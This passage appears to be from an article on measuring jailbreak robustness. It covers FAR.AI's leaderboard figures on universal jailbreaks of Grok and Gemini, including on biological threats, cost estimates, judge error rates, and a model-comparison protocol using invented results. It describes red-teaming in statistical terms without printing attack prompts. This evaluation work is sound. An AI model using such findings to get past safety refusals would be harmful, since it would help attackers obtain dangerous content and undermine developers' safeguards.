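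The shared pool also made versions easy to compare. The expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Grok looked more vulnerable than Gemini to both random and expert attacks, but the relative gap shrank as the attacker's skill increased. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok and 1.8% of those on Gemini, a ratio of 3.5. For expert attacks, the shares were 77% and 46%, a ratio of 1.7 (both ratios are own arithmetic).

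The prices also depend on how cost is defined. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks. Another estimate in the technical report, which accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, is $206 for the same model and domain. Timm and colleagues say the costs assume access to their tools and are better for comparing models than as actual prices.

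The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical limit based on the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks in that pool is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 333 tries on average. At exactly 0.3%, though, about one attacker in four would succeed within 100 tries (own arithmetic).

The limit is also hard to interpret for a particular model. The published formula includes each model's price per call and the number of tests per attack, and an attacker who skips the cheap first screen would run up to 13 times as many tests (own arithmetic). Yet the technical report gives the same $14,200 limit for every model, whether or not the attacker uses the screen. The entry is therefore safer to read as "none found" than as a price.

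The judge probably missed some universal jailbreaks. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If that miss rate held for every attack, one that worked on all requests would score about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold, and one that worked on 90% would usually fall short (own arithmetic). The miss rates for Grok and Gemini were similar, so their ranking relative to each other is probably right. The human-checked sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

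### A protocol for comparing two models

Suppose a tester wants to know whether model A or model B is safer against an adaptive attacker. The following design uses invented results.

Before the test, the tester writes 400 harmful goals and has people check that each is harmful. The tester then tests both models on all 400, along with an older model, C, which serves as a reference for later rounds. All three models also answer 200 fixed prompts.

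One attacker model, with open weights and stored code, can call the target 20 times per goal. Every turn of a conversation counts as a call. A trial run checks that the attacker doesn't refuse to attack. The same attacker then makes 20 attempts per goal without seeing the target's replies, as a control for the effect of adapting. Including the fixed prompts, the test makes at most 48,600 calls to the three models.

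The tester divides the goals into five runs of 80 and clears the attacker's memory between runs. Suppose the attacker succeeds on 80 goals against A and 48 against B, so their ASRs are 20% and 12%. In the five runs, A fails on 1, 3, 6, 9 and 13 more goals than B. These differences give a 95% interval of 0.6 to 15.4 points for the 8-point gap. If the tester instead treated all 400 goals as independent and the two models' failures as unrelated, the interval would be 2.9 to 13.1 points, but it would ignore chance variation that affects a whole run (own arithmetic).

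**Judge checks.** One judge guides the attack and another gives the final score. People who don't know which model wrote each response then check every response counted as a success, plus a random sample of each model's other responses. If they reject a success, the attacker resumes work on that goal with its unused attempts. Without this step, the judge's false alarms would end some attacks too early.

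Before the test, the tester chooses attack success rate (ASR) at 20 attempts as the main result and decides how large a gap would matter. If that threshold is 5 points, these results favour B but don't establish a gap that large. More runs would be the best use of any remaining budget.

The tester publishes the attacker's code and the exact model versions, settings and dates. The published results include the ASR at every budget from 1 to 20, the number of attacks that stopped early and why, and the human labels for each model. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend publishing records of individual attempts, which let readers recalculate the results for other budgets. The tester can remove the attack text from these records. FAR.AI published a redacted report and offers the full version to governments, leading developers and established security researchers on request.

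Testers should also publish their results for C. A later tester with a stronger attacker can then run it on C to find out how much of any change in scores is due to the attacker.
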